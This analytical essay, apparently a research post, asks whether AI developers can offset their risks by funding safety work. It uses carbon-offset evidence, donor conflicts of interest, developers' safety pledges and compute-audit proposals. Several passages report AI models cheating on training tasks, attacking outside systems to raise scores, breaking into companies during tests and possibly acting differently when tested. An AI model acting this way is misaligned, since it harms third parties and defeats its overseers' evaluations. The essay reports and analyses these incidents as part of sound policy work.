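| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Giving households efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Changing how US forests are managed | No significant reduction |

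The overall figure counts the last two rows as zero, which is a little harsh because a study can miss a small effect.

The projects failed for different reasons. Wind farms earn far more from electricity than from credits, so the credits rarely determined whether anyone built them. American forest owners could earn credits for storing more carbon in their trees than the regional average, but many had already been logging less than average for decades. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one too, and the researchers found no significant fall in firewood use.

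A later study, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects. Thirty-six of the projects slowed deforestation, but together the 44 claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Most of the excess came from the nine projects that issued the most credits, and the others overclaimed by a factor of about four.

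Swinfield and colleagues blame two choices left to the people running the projects. They chose the areas to compare their forests with, and tended to choose places that were easier to reach and had less forest to begin with. They could also choose among several ways of predicting future deforestation. Both they and the certifiers earned more from issuing more credits.

The two studies use some of the same forest evaluations, so they are not independent. But *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a wider review, also finds that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more.

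### Which failures carry over to AI

The biggest problem with the forest projects was the baseline, a forecast of what would have happened without them. The people running the projects could claim more credit by forecasting more destruction. AI developers face the same temptation when they argue that a more reckless company would lead the field if they closed, because the worse they imagine that company to be, the more good they can claim to be doing.

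Researchers can roughly check a forest project's baseline, meaning what would have happened without the project, by using satellites to observe similar forests. Even so, two teams that assessed the same 26 projects estimated that 10.5% and 18.5% of the credits were real, and they agreed only moderately about which projects had done well. Anthropic's baseline is harder to check because nobody can observe a similar world without Anthropic.

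AI safety also has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A charity can count the models it has tested or the hospitals it has helped, but to add these up, someone has to judge how much risk each one removes. A test might prevent a disaster, but only if a developer acts on the result. Some cookstove projects relied on efficiency ratings from laboratories, which may not match how stoves perform in homes. Similarly, a developer may rely on safety scores from tests that its models can detect, and the models may behave differently in real use.

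Grants for safety research can also have the forest owners' problem. The people best prepared to apply are often those who would have done the work anyway, and an applicant has an incentive to say the work depends on the grant. A funder could get some evidence by checking whether the projects it turns down go ahead anyway. For example, the new fund whose reviewers endorsed 91 applications in 2026 could pay for only 33. If it found out how many of the other 58 projects went ahead, it could roughly estimate how many of the 33 had needed its money. The estimate would be rough because other donors may have funded some of the 58.

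Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to issue forest credits only after measuring what happened, using assessors who gain nothing from a high estimate. For software attacks, a developer could similarly pay for defences first and claim an offset only after an outsider had checked the results. But this can't work for a rare catastrophe. If the risk is 1% a year and safety work halves it, the chance of a year without a catastrophe rises from 99% to 99.5%, so a year without one provides almost no evidence that the work succeeded.

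Buyers can allow for some failures by buying more credits than they need. *Embracing imperfection* discusses *buffer pools*, reserves of spare credits that cover losses, but considers them insufficient on their own. If 16% of credits are real, buying about six times as many would be enough on average. Buying extra doesn't help if all the credits come from a wind farm that somebody would have built anyway, because none of them reduces emissions.

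Romm and colleagues would phase out most carbon credits. *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), from Oxford's Smith School, reports Alshamsi's suggestion that companies could make "contribution claims" for some projects instead. A company that does this says what it has paid for but remains responsible for cutting its own emissions. An AI developer could likewise report its gifts to safety research without subtracting anything from the risk it creates. That would be more honest than claiming an offset nobody can measure, but the developer could no longer say that the gifts made its risk acceptable.

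### Feeling free to do wrong

Offsets might also change how the payer behaves. Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, found that households used 1% to 3% more electricity after joining an energy company's programme to offset all the emissions from it. They can't fully rule out that some households joined because they expected to use more. Even if the programme caused the increase, the increase matters much less than the quality of the credits. A household that uses 3% more electricity still has lower net emissions if the credits offset at least 3% of the emissions they are meant to.

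Psychologists call it *moral licensing* when doing something good makes people feel free to do something bad. In one experiment, people who had imagined giving to charity cheated more afterwards. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

The licensing effect has mostly failed to show up in newer experiments. For *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) picked studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did when repeated. In 20%, people who had done something good went on to behave better, which is the opposite of licensing. The remaining 72% showed no effect.

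Moral licensing may depend on having an audience. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for unpublished results, they found an effect of about half a standard deviation when participants were being watched and no effect otherwise. This could explain why the effect so often disappears online. Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, pooled 217 results and found reliable licensing only in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, rather than a chance to do more good.

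Moral licensing is probably a small risk for a subscriber who donates privately. The evidence for it is strongest in situations like that of an employee who announces a pledge to colleagues and then has to decide whether to work on a risky project. But nobody has tested this on AI researchers, and we may not learn much about a career from short experiments with strangers.

Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, studied 89 oil companies, carmakers and airlines. Those that bought carbon credits did not differ significantly from the others in how much they had cut their own emissions or in the targets they had set. One likely reason is that they spent so little on credits. Even the top five buyers spent an average of only 1% of what they invested in their businesses. For airlines that bought credits on a large scale, however, the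 purchases competed for money with efforts to cut their own emissions.

A developer's small gift to an outside charity probably won't change how the developer behaves. A gift large enough to offset the developer's risks might come partly out of its own safety budget, and then only the rest would be additional safety funding.

### Noticing the harm

People who defend offsets think offsetting can make the payer more careful. In 2023, a ChatGPT user who expected to pay $480 for the service over two years promised $240 to each of two AI safety organisations. The donor thought a lot of harm happens because people don't keep track of what they contribute to, and that most would otherwise pay for the chatbot and do nothing. The donor had no principled reason for matching the subscription dollar for dollar, but thought it was an easy rule to agree on.

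The donor also hoped that a public promise would show others that somebody cared enough to pay, making it easier for them to act together. This is a good reason to announce an offset, though having an audience also seems to produce moral licensing.

Offsets can also raise total funding for safety, but only if people give more than they would have given anyway. If the subscriber starts calling her existing annual donation an offset, she adds no funding, so the donation fails the first condition. If thinking about her subscription leads her to give another $100, that money is additional unless she takes it from another safety charity.

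### Employees who fund their own side

In a 2026 debate about what share of their salary a developer's employees should donate, several people objected to the whole idea. One called economic reasoning a way of subverting moral obligations. Another thought a promise to fund "safety causes" constrains an employee very little, because the money might speed up capabilities or even make AI systems harder to align.

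A more practical objection was that someone who gives to organisations they admire has a good reason to keep earning a lot, and therefore to do whatever the company asks. The person who raised this proposed that employees "burn" nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 by giving it to a random ineffective charity. That would make it easier to refuse a bad project or resign, but the money would no longer reduce any risk, so it would not be an offset.

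Another objection is that when safety researchers fund the strategy they already follow at work, any error in that strategy undermines both their job and their donation. Suppose a researcher thinks their company's approach to alignment has an even chance of working. If it works, their job removes 5 units of harm. If it fails, their job adds 10 by helping the company build a dangerous system. They can donate to more research on the same approach, which removes 10 units if the approach works and none if it fails. Or they can fund something that removes 10 units only if the approach fails, such as a campaign for slower development.

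| Donation | If the approach works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 removed | 10 added | 2.5 added |
| More of the same approach | 15 removed | 10 added | 2.5 removed |
| Something that helps if it fails | 5 removed | 0 | 2.5 removed |

The two donations do equally well on average, so someone who cares only about expected harm could choose either. But only the second guarantees that the researcher doesn't leave other people worse off. Anyone who thinks it is unfair to gamble with strangers' safety should prefer it. It may be hard to choose in practice, because it means giving money to people who think your work is a mistake.

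### Investing in AI to pay for safety

One of Anthropic's first investors has described a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The investor thinks Anthropic would have raised the same amount without this money, perhaps on better terms. If so, the investment added little risk and moved some of the profit to someone who would spend it on safety.

The investor also argues that AI shares pay off most when AI progresses quickly, which is when safety work needs the most money. Suppose $100 of AI shares will be worth $200 if progress is fast and $40 if it is slow, while $100 of ordinary shares will be worth $120 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, both investments are worth $120 on average. But if a dollar of safety work removes 3 units of harm when progress is fast and 1 when it is slow, spending the proceeds on safety work removes an average of 320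 units with the AI shares and 240 with the ordinary shares.

The conclusion reverses if progress is too fast for researchers to use the money well. If a dollar removes only half a unit in that case, the AI shares remove 70 units on average and the ordinary shares remove 90.

Either way, the investor has to subtract the harm of financing the company. This harm is probably smaller for someone who buys existing shares on the stock market, because the money goes to the previous owner, though strong demand helps the company sell new shares at a good price. For someone who buys new shares, the harm depends largely on whether others would have supplied the money. Investors who claim this are again choosing a baseline that benefits them, though the claim may well be true of Anthropic, since plenty of investors were interested in AI at the time.

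Critics reply that, besides supplying money, an investment can look like an endorsement, and that it makes the investor less likely to criticise the company later or to support regulation that would lower its value. The early investor agreed that the appearance of approval was a serious concern, but didn't think the world would obviously have been better without the investment. One critic suggested that investors publish their worries about a company before they buy, so that prospective employees can take them into account. That seems an easy precaution, and it would give others a record they could use to hold the investor to account.

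### Donors who profit from a developer's success

Employees who own shares have the same conflict of interest. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees and was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a researcher named Coxon resigned publicly over the danger of AI after four months, two months before any shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said.

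Promising shares to charity removes only part of an employee's motive for wanting the company to do well. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity pointed out that colleagues would give far larger sums to similar causes. An employee who cares about those causes therefore wants the company to do well even if they own no shares. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that OpenAI sees it as an advantage that the foundation's giving can grow with the company's commercial success. But a law that slowed OpenAI down might also shrink the foundation's safety budget.

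These donors may influence which kinds of safety work survive. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects groups that test models or do alignment research to benefit most from Anthropic's wealth, and groups that campaign to halt frontier development, such as PauseAI, to get little. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that this could happen without anybody planning it, because the donors share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in the company. It also considers the reply that thousands of employees hold many different views and that some may fund the company's critics, which can be checked against the grants they make.

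The conflict is sharpest for organisations that check developers' work. Transformer reports that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter than that. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large developers. Several other safety organisations have published no policy on gifts from developers' staff.

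Refusing all such gifts would protect an evaluator's independence, but it could mean turning down what may become the field's largest source of money. A donor could reduce the evaluator's dependence by paying for several years in advance, with no right to take the money back. The evaluator could then publish a damaging report without losing next year's budget, though it would still have to think about who might renew the grant.

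## Developers' safety commitments and how they can be checked

Frontier developers have made public promises about safety spending since at least 2023, and some are now old enough to judge. Of the seven conditions for a credible offset, the three most useful for judging these promises are additional spending, independent researchers and outside checks.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, ran the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

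In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to work led by its new Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team with three of the four years left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it the promised 20%.

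OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, was hard to check even before it failed. If the company had secured 100 units by that date, it had promised the team 20, and that amount would stay the same even if the company later had 1,000 units and 20 was only 2% of them. The wording also left unclear whether the team should get a quarter of its compute each year or could be made to wait until the fourth. Only OpenAI's staff could measure what the team had received, and the public learned of the shortfall because some of them spoke about it.

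If OpenAI had kept its promise, the compute would probably have been additional, because other teams in the company wanted it. But the safety team worked for OpenAI, so it had no way to make the company provide the compute.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation, with shares then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health, including cures for diseases, and on "AI resilience", which means helping society to cope with the risks of AI. The announcement included no deadline for spending the money.

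The foundation planned to spend $1 billion in 2026. At that rate, the full pledge would take 25 years to spend. That money also has to cover life sciences, the effect of AI on jobs, and community programmes. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety is a quarter of the 2026 plan and 1% of the pledge.

The other grants may do a great deal of good, but medical research, like the malaria donation, doesn't make an AI catastrophe less likely. Even the resilience programme includes work on how AI affects children, which has little to do with losing control of AI systems. Describing the $25 billion as a safety budget counts a lot of medical research as safety spending.

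OpenAI, the company, also probably can't claim the foundation's grants as its own offset. The shares went to a nonprofit that already controlled the business, so they weren't simply a gift. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation, which makes the foundation less independent than an ordinary charity. Without a list of the foundation's resilience grants, outsiders can't check whether the $250 million is being paid out.

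### Money for outside researchers and defenders

In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. This is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that the institute had already approved through its own process, and would not affect which ones the institute chose.

The extra projects funded by OpenAI's $7.5 million gift had passed review and still needed money, which is good evidence that the gift paid for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. The researchers don't depend on OpenAI's opinion of their results, and a government body can confirm what it received. But the gift is very small compared with a bill that could run to billions of dollars a year.

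OpenAI has also promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, part of it as subsidised access to its own tools. The money is at least aimed at a harm OpenAI has contributed to, since its models have broken into other companies. But subsidised access can cost a company less than its stated value. Suppose, with invented figures, that $600 million is cash and $400 million is access at list price, which costs OpenAI $150 million to provide. OpenAI would then spend $750 million. The discount doesn't make a hospital safer if it would have bought the tools anyway, and a hospital that comes to rely on them may later pay full price. To judge this promise, outsiders would need separate figures for the cash and the access, and a list of who received each.

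### Promises that Anthropic has changed

Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates and logs any changes to them. In an entry dated 5 May 2026, it moved the target for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to put the resources into another goal that it thought would do more for safety in the meantime. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical of one idea, isolated computer networks, for the next year or two.

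A developer can still miss its targets under this system, but anyone can see when it does and read the reason. OpenAI's 2023 promise did not provide for this kind of public disclosure.

A more serious change concerned when Anthropic would stop. Its first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version dropped such commitments to slow down or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list that includes this complaint, along with a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei cited costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other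 considerations forced it to take several of them. If he is right, Anthropic would have taken those steps anyway.

Amodei's list also includes a recent gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all shares, the gift was worth about $75 billion at November's valuation, three times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, so it can't use them to make Anthropic more careful. The gift will offset the risks Anthropic adds only to the extent that the fund spends it on reducing them.

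Anthropic made a smaller commitment on jobs in its prospectus, promising $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This work could lead to better policies for translators, but studying job losses doesn't by itself prevent them.

### Moving staff to security

Developers can also commit staff time to safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers stopped training new models to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

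Also in April, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to the practice tasks it uses in trial-and-error training. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating, and returned the faulty tasks to use only after fixing them. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside computer systems to get a better score. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree, so the repairs may well have prevented some harm.

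It is hard to tell how much of this work Anthropic would have done anyway. A company whose most valuable possession is its models has strong commercial reasons to protect them from theft, and its customers want a reliable product. Anthropic also says it overlooked the tests it uses to evaluate models, especially those run by outside organisations, and its models broke into three companies during such tests. It planned to review the incidents with METR, but so far most of what outsiders know about the April effort comes from Anthropic itself.

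### Six per cent of a week's research

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in one sample week, according to its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the week as 13 to 20 July.

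Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. The company counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that compute does not capture all safety effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

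One week is still a small sample. That week ended ten days before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other companies, and the share may have changed since. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which should make clear whether the week was typical.

A 6% share means that Anthropic uses about 6.4 cents' worth of compute on safety for every dollar's worth it uses on other research. If five cents of safety work offset a dollar of development, as in the earlier illustration, that would be slightly more than enough. If spillovers raised the requirement to twelve and a half cents, it would be about half of what was needed. Nobody knows the true requirement, so the 6% share doesn't show whether Anthropic offsets its risk.

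The share of research compute spent on safety also cannot show whether the safety work is additional. If Anthropic doubled its research compute and kept the share at 6%, it would double both its safety work and the work that adds to the risk.

OpenAI has been less specific. *Research acceleration* (2026), its account of how AI speeds up its research, does not give safety's share. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September of a shift of 5% to 10% towards safety. This is hard to interpret without a starting point. If safety had 5% of research compute, moving 10% of all research compute to it would triple its share to 15%, while increasing the safety budget by 10% would raise its share only to 5.5%.

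Research shares can also leave out some of a developer's safety spending, such as the compute OpenAI uses for safety monitoring, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A company could do little safety research and still spend heavily on monitoring its models, or the reverse.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a good place to look for a company's total spending on safety, because the company can be liable if it misleads investors there. Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. According to The Indian Express's summary of the review, Anthropic didn't disclose how much it had spent on safety research and said the returns on its safety investments were currently unclear. It also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

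Anthropic may have meant either profit or risk reduction by "returns." If it meant profit, its uncertainty slightly strengthens the case for additionality, since a company interested only in money would be slow to fund work with no clear payoff. If it meant risk reduction, the company doesn't know how much its own safety work achieves, and so can't say how much harm that work offsets.

Anthropic published a full version of its IPO filing on 26 October. In it, the company warns of its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Anthropic also revealed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Mowshowitz, who read the filing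 closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

The accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of Anthropic's safety compute. The company's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and research uses most of its compute. If research accounted for between half and all of those expenses, and 6% of the research spending went to safety, the safety compute cost between $270 million and $540 million for the six months, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a year. Salaries would add to this.

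The earlier calculations put Anthropic's share of the full bill at $0.4 billion, $13 billion or $43 billion a year, depending on the assumptions. Its safety compute would cover the first figure but less than a tenth of the second. This comparison favors Anthropic because it treats all the safety compute as additional.

### How auditors could check compute

The only evidence for most of these figures is currently the developer's word. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that developers regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors verify the reports, ideally with help from governments (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The proposal is mainly intended for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, but the reports could also be used to check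 whether a developer had kept a promise like OpenAI's.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this would work.

1. *The developer logs every job.* Each entry records how long the job ran, on what kind of chip and who started it. For research, the log also points to the code and data. For a customer's request, it shows which model answered and whether the exchange will feed into training. For monitoring, it shows which work the monitor was watching.
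2. *The developer sorts and adds up the jobs.* It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and uses both AI and people to separate capability research from everything else. It also estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. *The developer publishes the totals,* perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, estimates the error and lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer did not count as capability research.
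4. *An outside auditor verifies the report.*

Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the published split, and that there is no significant compute they can't see. A developer could keep an accurate log for one data centre and still mislead people if it did most of its research in another.

OpenAI's experience in August shows why total compute matters. After signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. OpenAI reports that in the following week, compute for models of that class fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Someone who saw only the figures for Astra-class models would have thought that research had slowed sharply, when total compute use in the training work OpenAI analysed had hardly changed.

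Dean and Larsen use invented percentages to illustrate what a published report could look like. In their example, the developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for misuse checks, and 21% for serving customers, including a small part that feeds into training. The remaining 7% is idle. This developer could truthfully say that it used 4% of its compute, or about 6% of its research compute, for research that didn't advance capabilities. If it also counted the misuse checks, it could say 8% of all compute. Developers that promise a percentage therefore need to specify what it is a percentage of. OpenAI did so in its 2023 promise but didn't reveal how much compute that total was.

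The report would be more reliable if developers faced serious penalties for lying in it. Dean and Larsen would start by including it in the safety framework that California already requires, then move it to financial disclosures or to a regulation with strong penalties. They expect that a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would also order more internal checks.

They also think their basic method isn't robust enough when a developer has a strong incentive to mislead, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the improved method could check a large cut in capability research, such as their example of a fall to 20%, but not the 4% that went to other research, because the possible error is larger than that share. Small safety budgets may need separate audits of individual projects.

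### Deciding what counts as capability research

The split depends on how "capabilities activities" are defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition. They want cuts to the compute for these activities to slow AI progress even if developers change their activities or describe them differently to suit the rule. They also want informed people to usually agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

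The simplest definition would count everything a developer does. Westover and Sheffield admit that this would meet all their requirements, but they exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development. The first exclusion would let developers under a limit use their remaining compute to make AI safer. The second would let them keep serving customers, which spreads the power of AI and knowledge about what it can do. Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both exclusions if people found them too hard to judge.

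In doubtful cases, they prefer to count too much as capability research, because if a project that speeds up AI is left out of the total, the developer can expand it freely and the limit stops working. Counting a project that doesn't speed up AI takes away some of the developer's room under the limit. They don't mind mistakes about work that uses very little compute, because it hardly affects the total.

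This preference also suits offsets. Suppose 90 of 100 units of research clearly advance capabilities, 4 clearly serve only safety, and 6 do both. Counting the mixed work as safety gives a safety share of 10%, and counting it as capability research gives 4%. A developer that promised 10% would have to do more safety-only research under the second rule. If that rule is too strict, the public gets extra protection, whereas the first rule might let the developer count a chatbot improvement as safety work.

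The same rule would probably lower Anthropic's figure. Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it served safety and capabilities equally, but Dean and Larsen would count anything that helps capabilities. Work that mainly served safety but helped capabilities a little could be part of Anthropic's 6% and still fail their test.

Counting this way could discourage useful projects. The project in the earlier example, which removed 10 units of harm and added back 6, was still worth funding. But a developer that wanted to publish a high safety share might drop it for one with no effect on capabilities and little effect on safety. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing a separate total for mixed work, so that a regulator could count it as capability research while a donor looked at it more closely.

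Work that isn't capability research doesn't necessarily count as safety work for an offset. A better menu in a chatbot app could qualify as narrow product development, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. The descriptions of randomly chosen projects would help, because readers could count how many of the 30 were product work of this kind.

### Who checks now

Until such audits exist, outsiders depend on the access developers give them. METR has reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

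METR, an outside group, was therefore able to review a developer's argument about risk and publish an unfavourable verdict, but no comparable review has confirmed the 6%. Anthropic says it will place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the compute shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will do this even if no other developer does, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

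The table applies the three tests to the main commitments.

| Commitment | Additional? | Independent of the developer? | Verified by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute, 2023 | Probably, had it arrived | No | No, former staff revealed the shortfall |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Doubtful as an offset for the company | Partly, many shared directors | Not without a list of grants |
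| OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project | Probably | Yes | Yes, for the amount |
| OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence | Partly, depending on who would have bought the tools | Partly, defenders use OpenAI's tools | Not without separate figures for cash and access |
| Anthropic's staff moves in 2026 | Partly, security also protects the business | No | No |
| Anthropic's 6% of research compute | Unknown | No | Not yet, evaluators planned |

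The smallest commitment is the easiest to check, because OpenAI handed over both the money and the choice of projects, so outsiders don't have to rely on its account of what happened next. Companies or people close to them kept control of most of the larger commitments. A developer could give up control of compute in the same way, by letting an outside body decide which safety researchers may use a fixed number of its chips each month. Those researchers would notice immediately if they didn't get access, and unlike Leike's team, they could say so without resigning first.

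## Funding safety work from customers, taxes or slower development

A developer that kept all those commitments would still be building more capable models while it paid for safety work. It could also slow down, which would give safety researchers more time but shrink its lead. In a model published in November 2026, the economist Gan compares what the two options would cost customers.

### Three uses for the same chips

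Gan imagines a single developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its stock of compute doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. At any point before then, people might permanently lose control of AI. Gan assumes the danger is over if they reach the end without losing control.

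Extra compute for safety has to come from either customer service capacity or capability research. If it comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but subscribers reach their usage limits sooner or wait longer for answers. Taking it from capability research leaves current service unchanged but delays better models.

A regulator in the model limits how much service customers may lose, then looks for the division of compute with the lowest risk of catastrophe. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the services customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

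### Risk per month and risk per step

When development runs at full speed, half of the risk in the model is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which builds up each month an AI model is running. The other half is transition risk, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower development increases total state risk and leaves the transition risk of each gain unchanged.

Slowing down can still be worthwhile, because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Gan writes the hazard as:

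*hazard = (risk per month + risk per step × steps per month) × e^(−S)*

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. When safety work gets 5% of compute, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of work reduces all later danger by about 8%. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, since a developer also learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so tripling that share speeds up learning overall by only 37%.

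Suppose that spending two extra months at some level of capability adds 1 unit of danger. Two months of learning removes about 16% of the danger still to come, so the delay is worthwhile if more than about 6 units lie ahead. Slowing down therefore helps most near the start. If nobody learned anything from safety research, slowing down would only make the dangerous period longer.

### From 75% to 51%

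In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with development at full speed. If customers give up compute at a steady rate, safety work can use 14.8% of compute under the 11.5% limit, and the probability falls to 58%.

It falls further, to 51%, if the developer does most of the safety work early. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety work protects against more of the danger. It also takes less service away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so a given share of compute provides less service.

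If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. At this price, letting the regulator slow capability research as well improves either result by less than one percentage point.

The result changes if customers are willing to give up more. The table shows the lowest risk Gan found, starting from 75%.

| Services customers give up | Customers fund all the extra safety work | Research may slow too, and customers can use the chips it frees at the end | Research may slow too, but customers can't use those chips |
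|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

Each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last, while researchers learn less from each addition to safety compute. A society that will accept only a small sacrifice therefore doesn't need to slow capability research, but reducing risk much further requires slowing it.

The first row also shows that even the best use of that budget leaves about two thirds of the original risk in the 75% case and just over half in the 25% case.

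### When capability research should give up compute

Which source does less harm depends on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If customers can use them at once, customers' share of compute jumps to 95%, and any delay postpones that increase. If chips built for training are poorly suited to serving customers, customers' share stays at 45% and they lose less from a delay.

Suppose a developer has already raised its safety share to 14.8% at customers' expense. Taking one more percentage point of compute from research would remove 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because safety researchers would get more time, but it would also delay the end of the period by about three days. Which source is better depends on how much of all compute customers will be able to use afterwards, and Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5%. Above that share, the harm from the delay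 outweighs the extra reduction in danger, so it is better to take the point from customers than from research, and below it the reverse is true.

The answer also depends on how much compute research already has. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so halving research compute cuts speed by only 29%. A developer with a very large research share loses little time by giving up one percentage point. Gan finds that above a research share of 64%, taking compute from research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use later.

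Anthropic's accounts suggest it has passed that level. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. On the 2026 figure, extra safety compute should come from Anthropic's capability research rather than from subscribers. But the 73% includes free users, staff use and some safety work, so the research share could still be below 64%.

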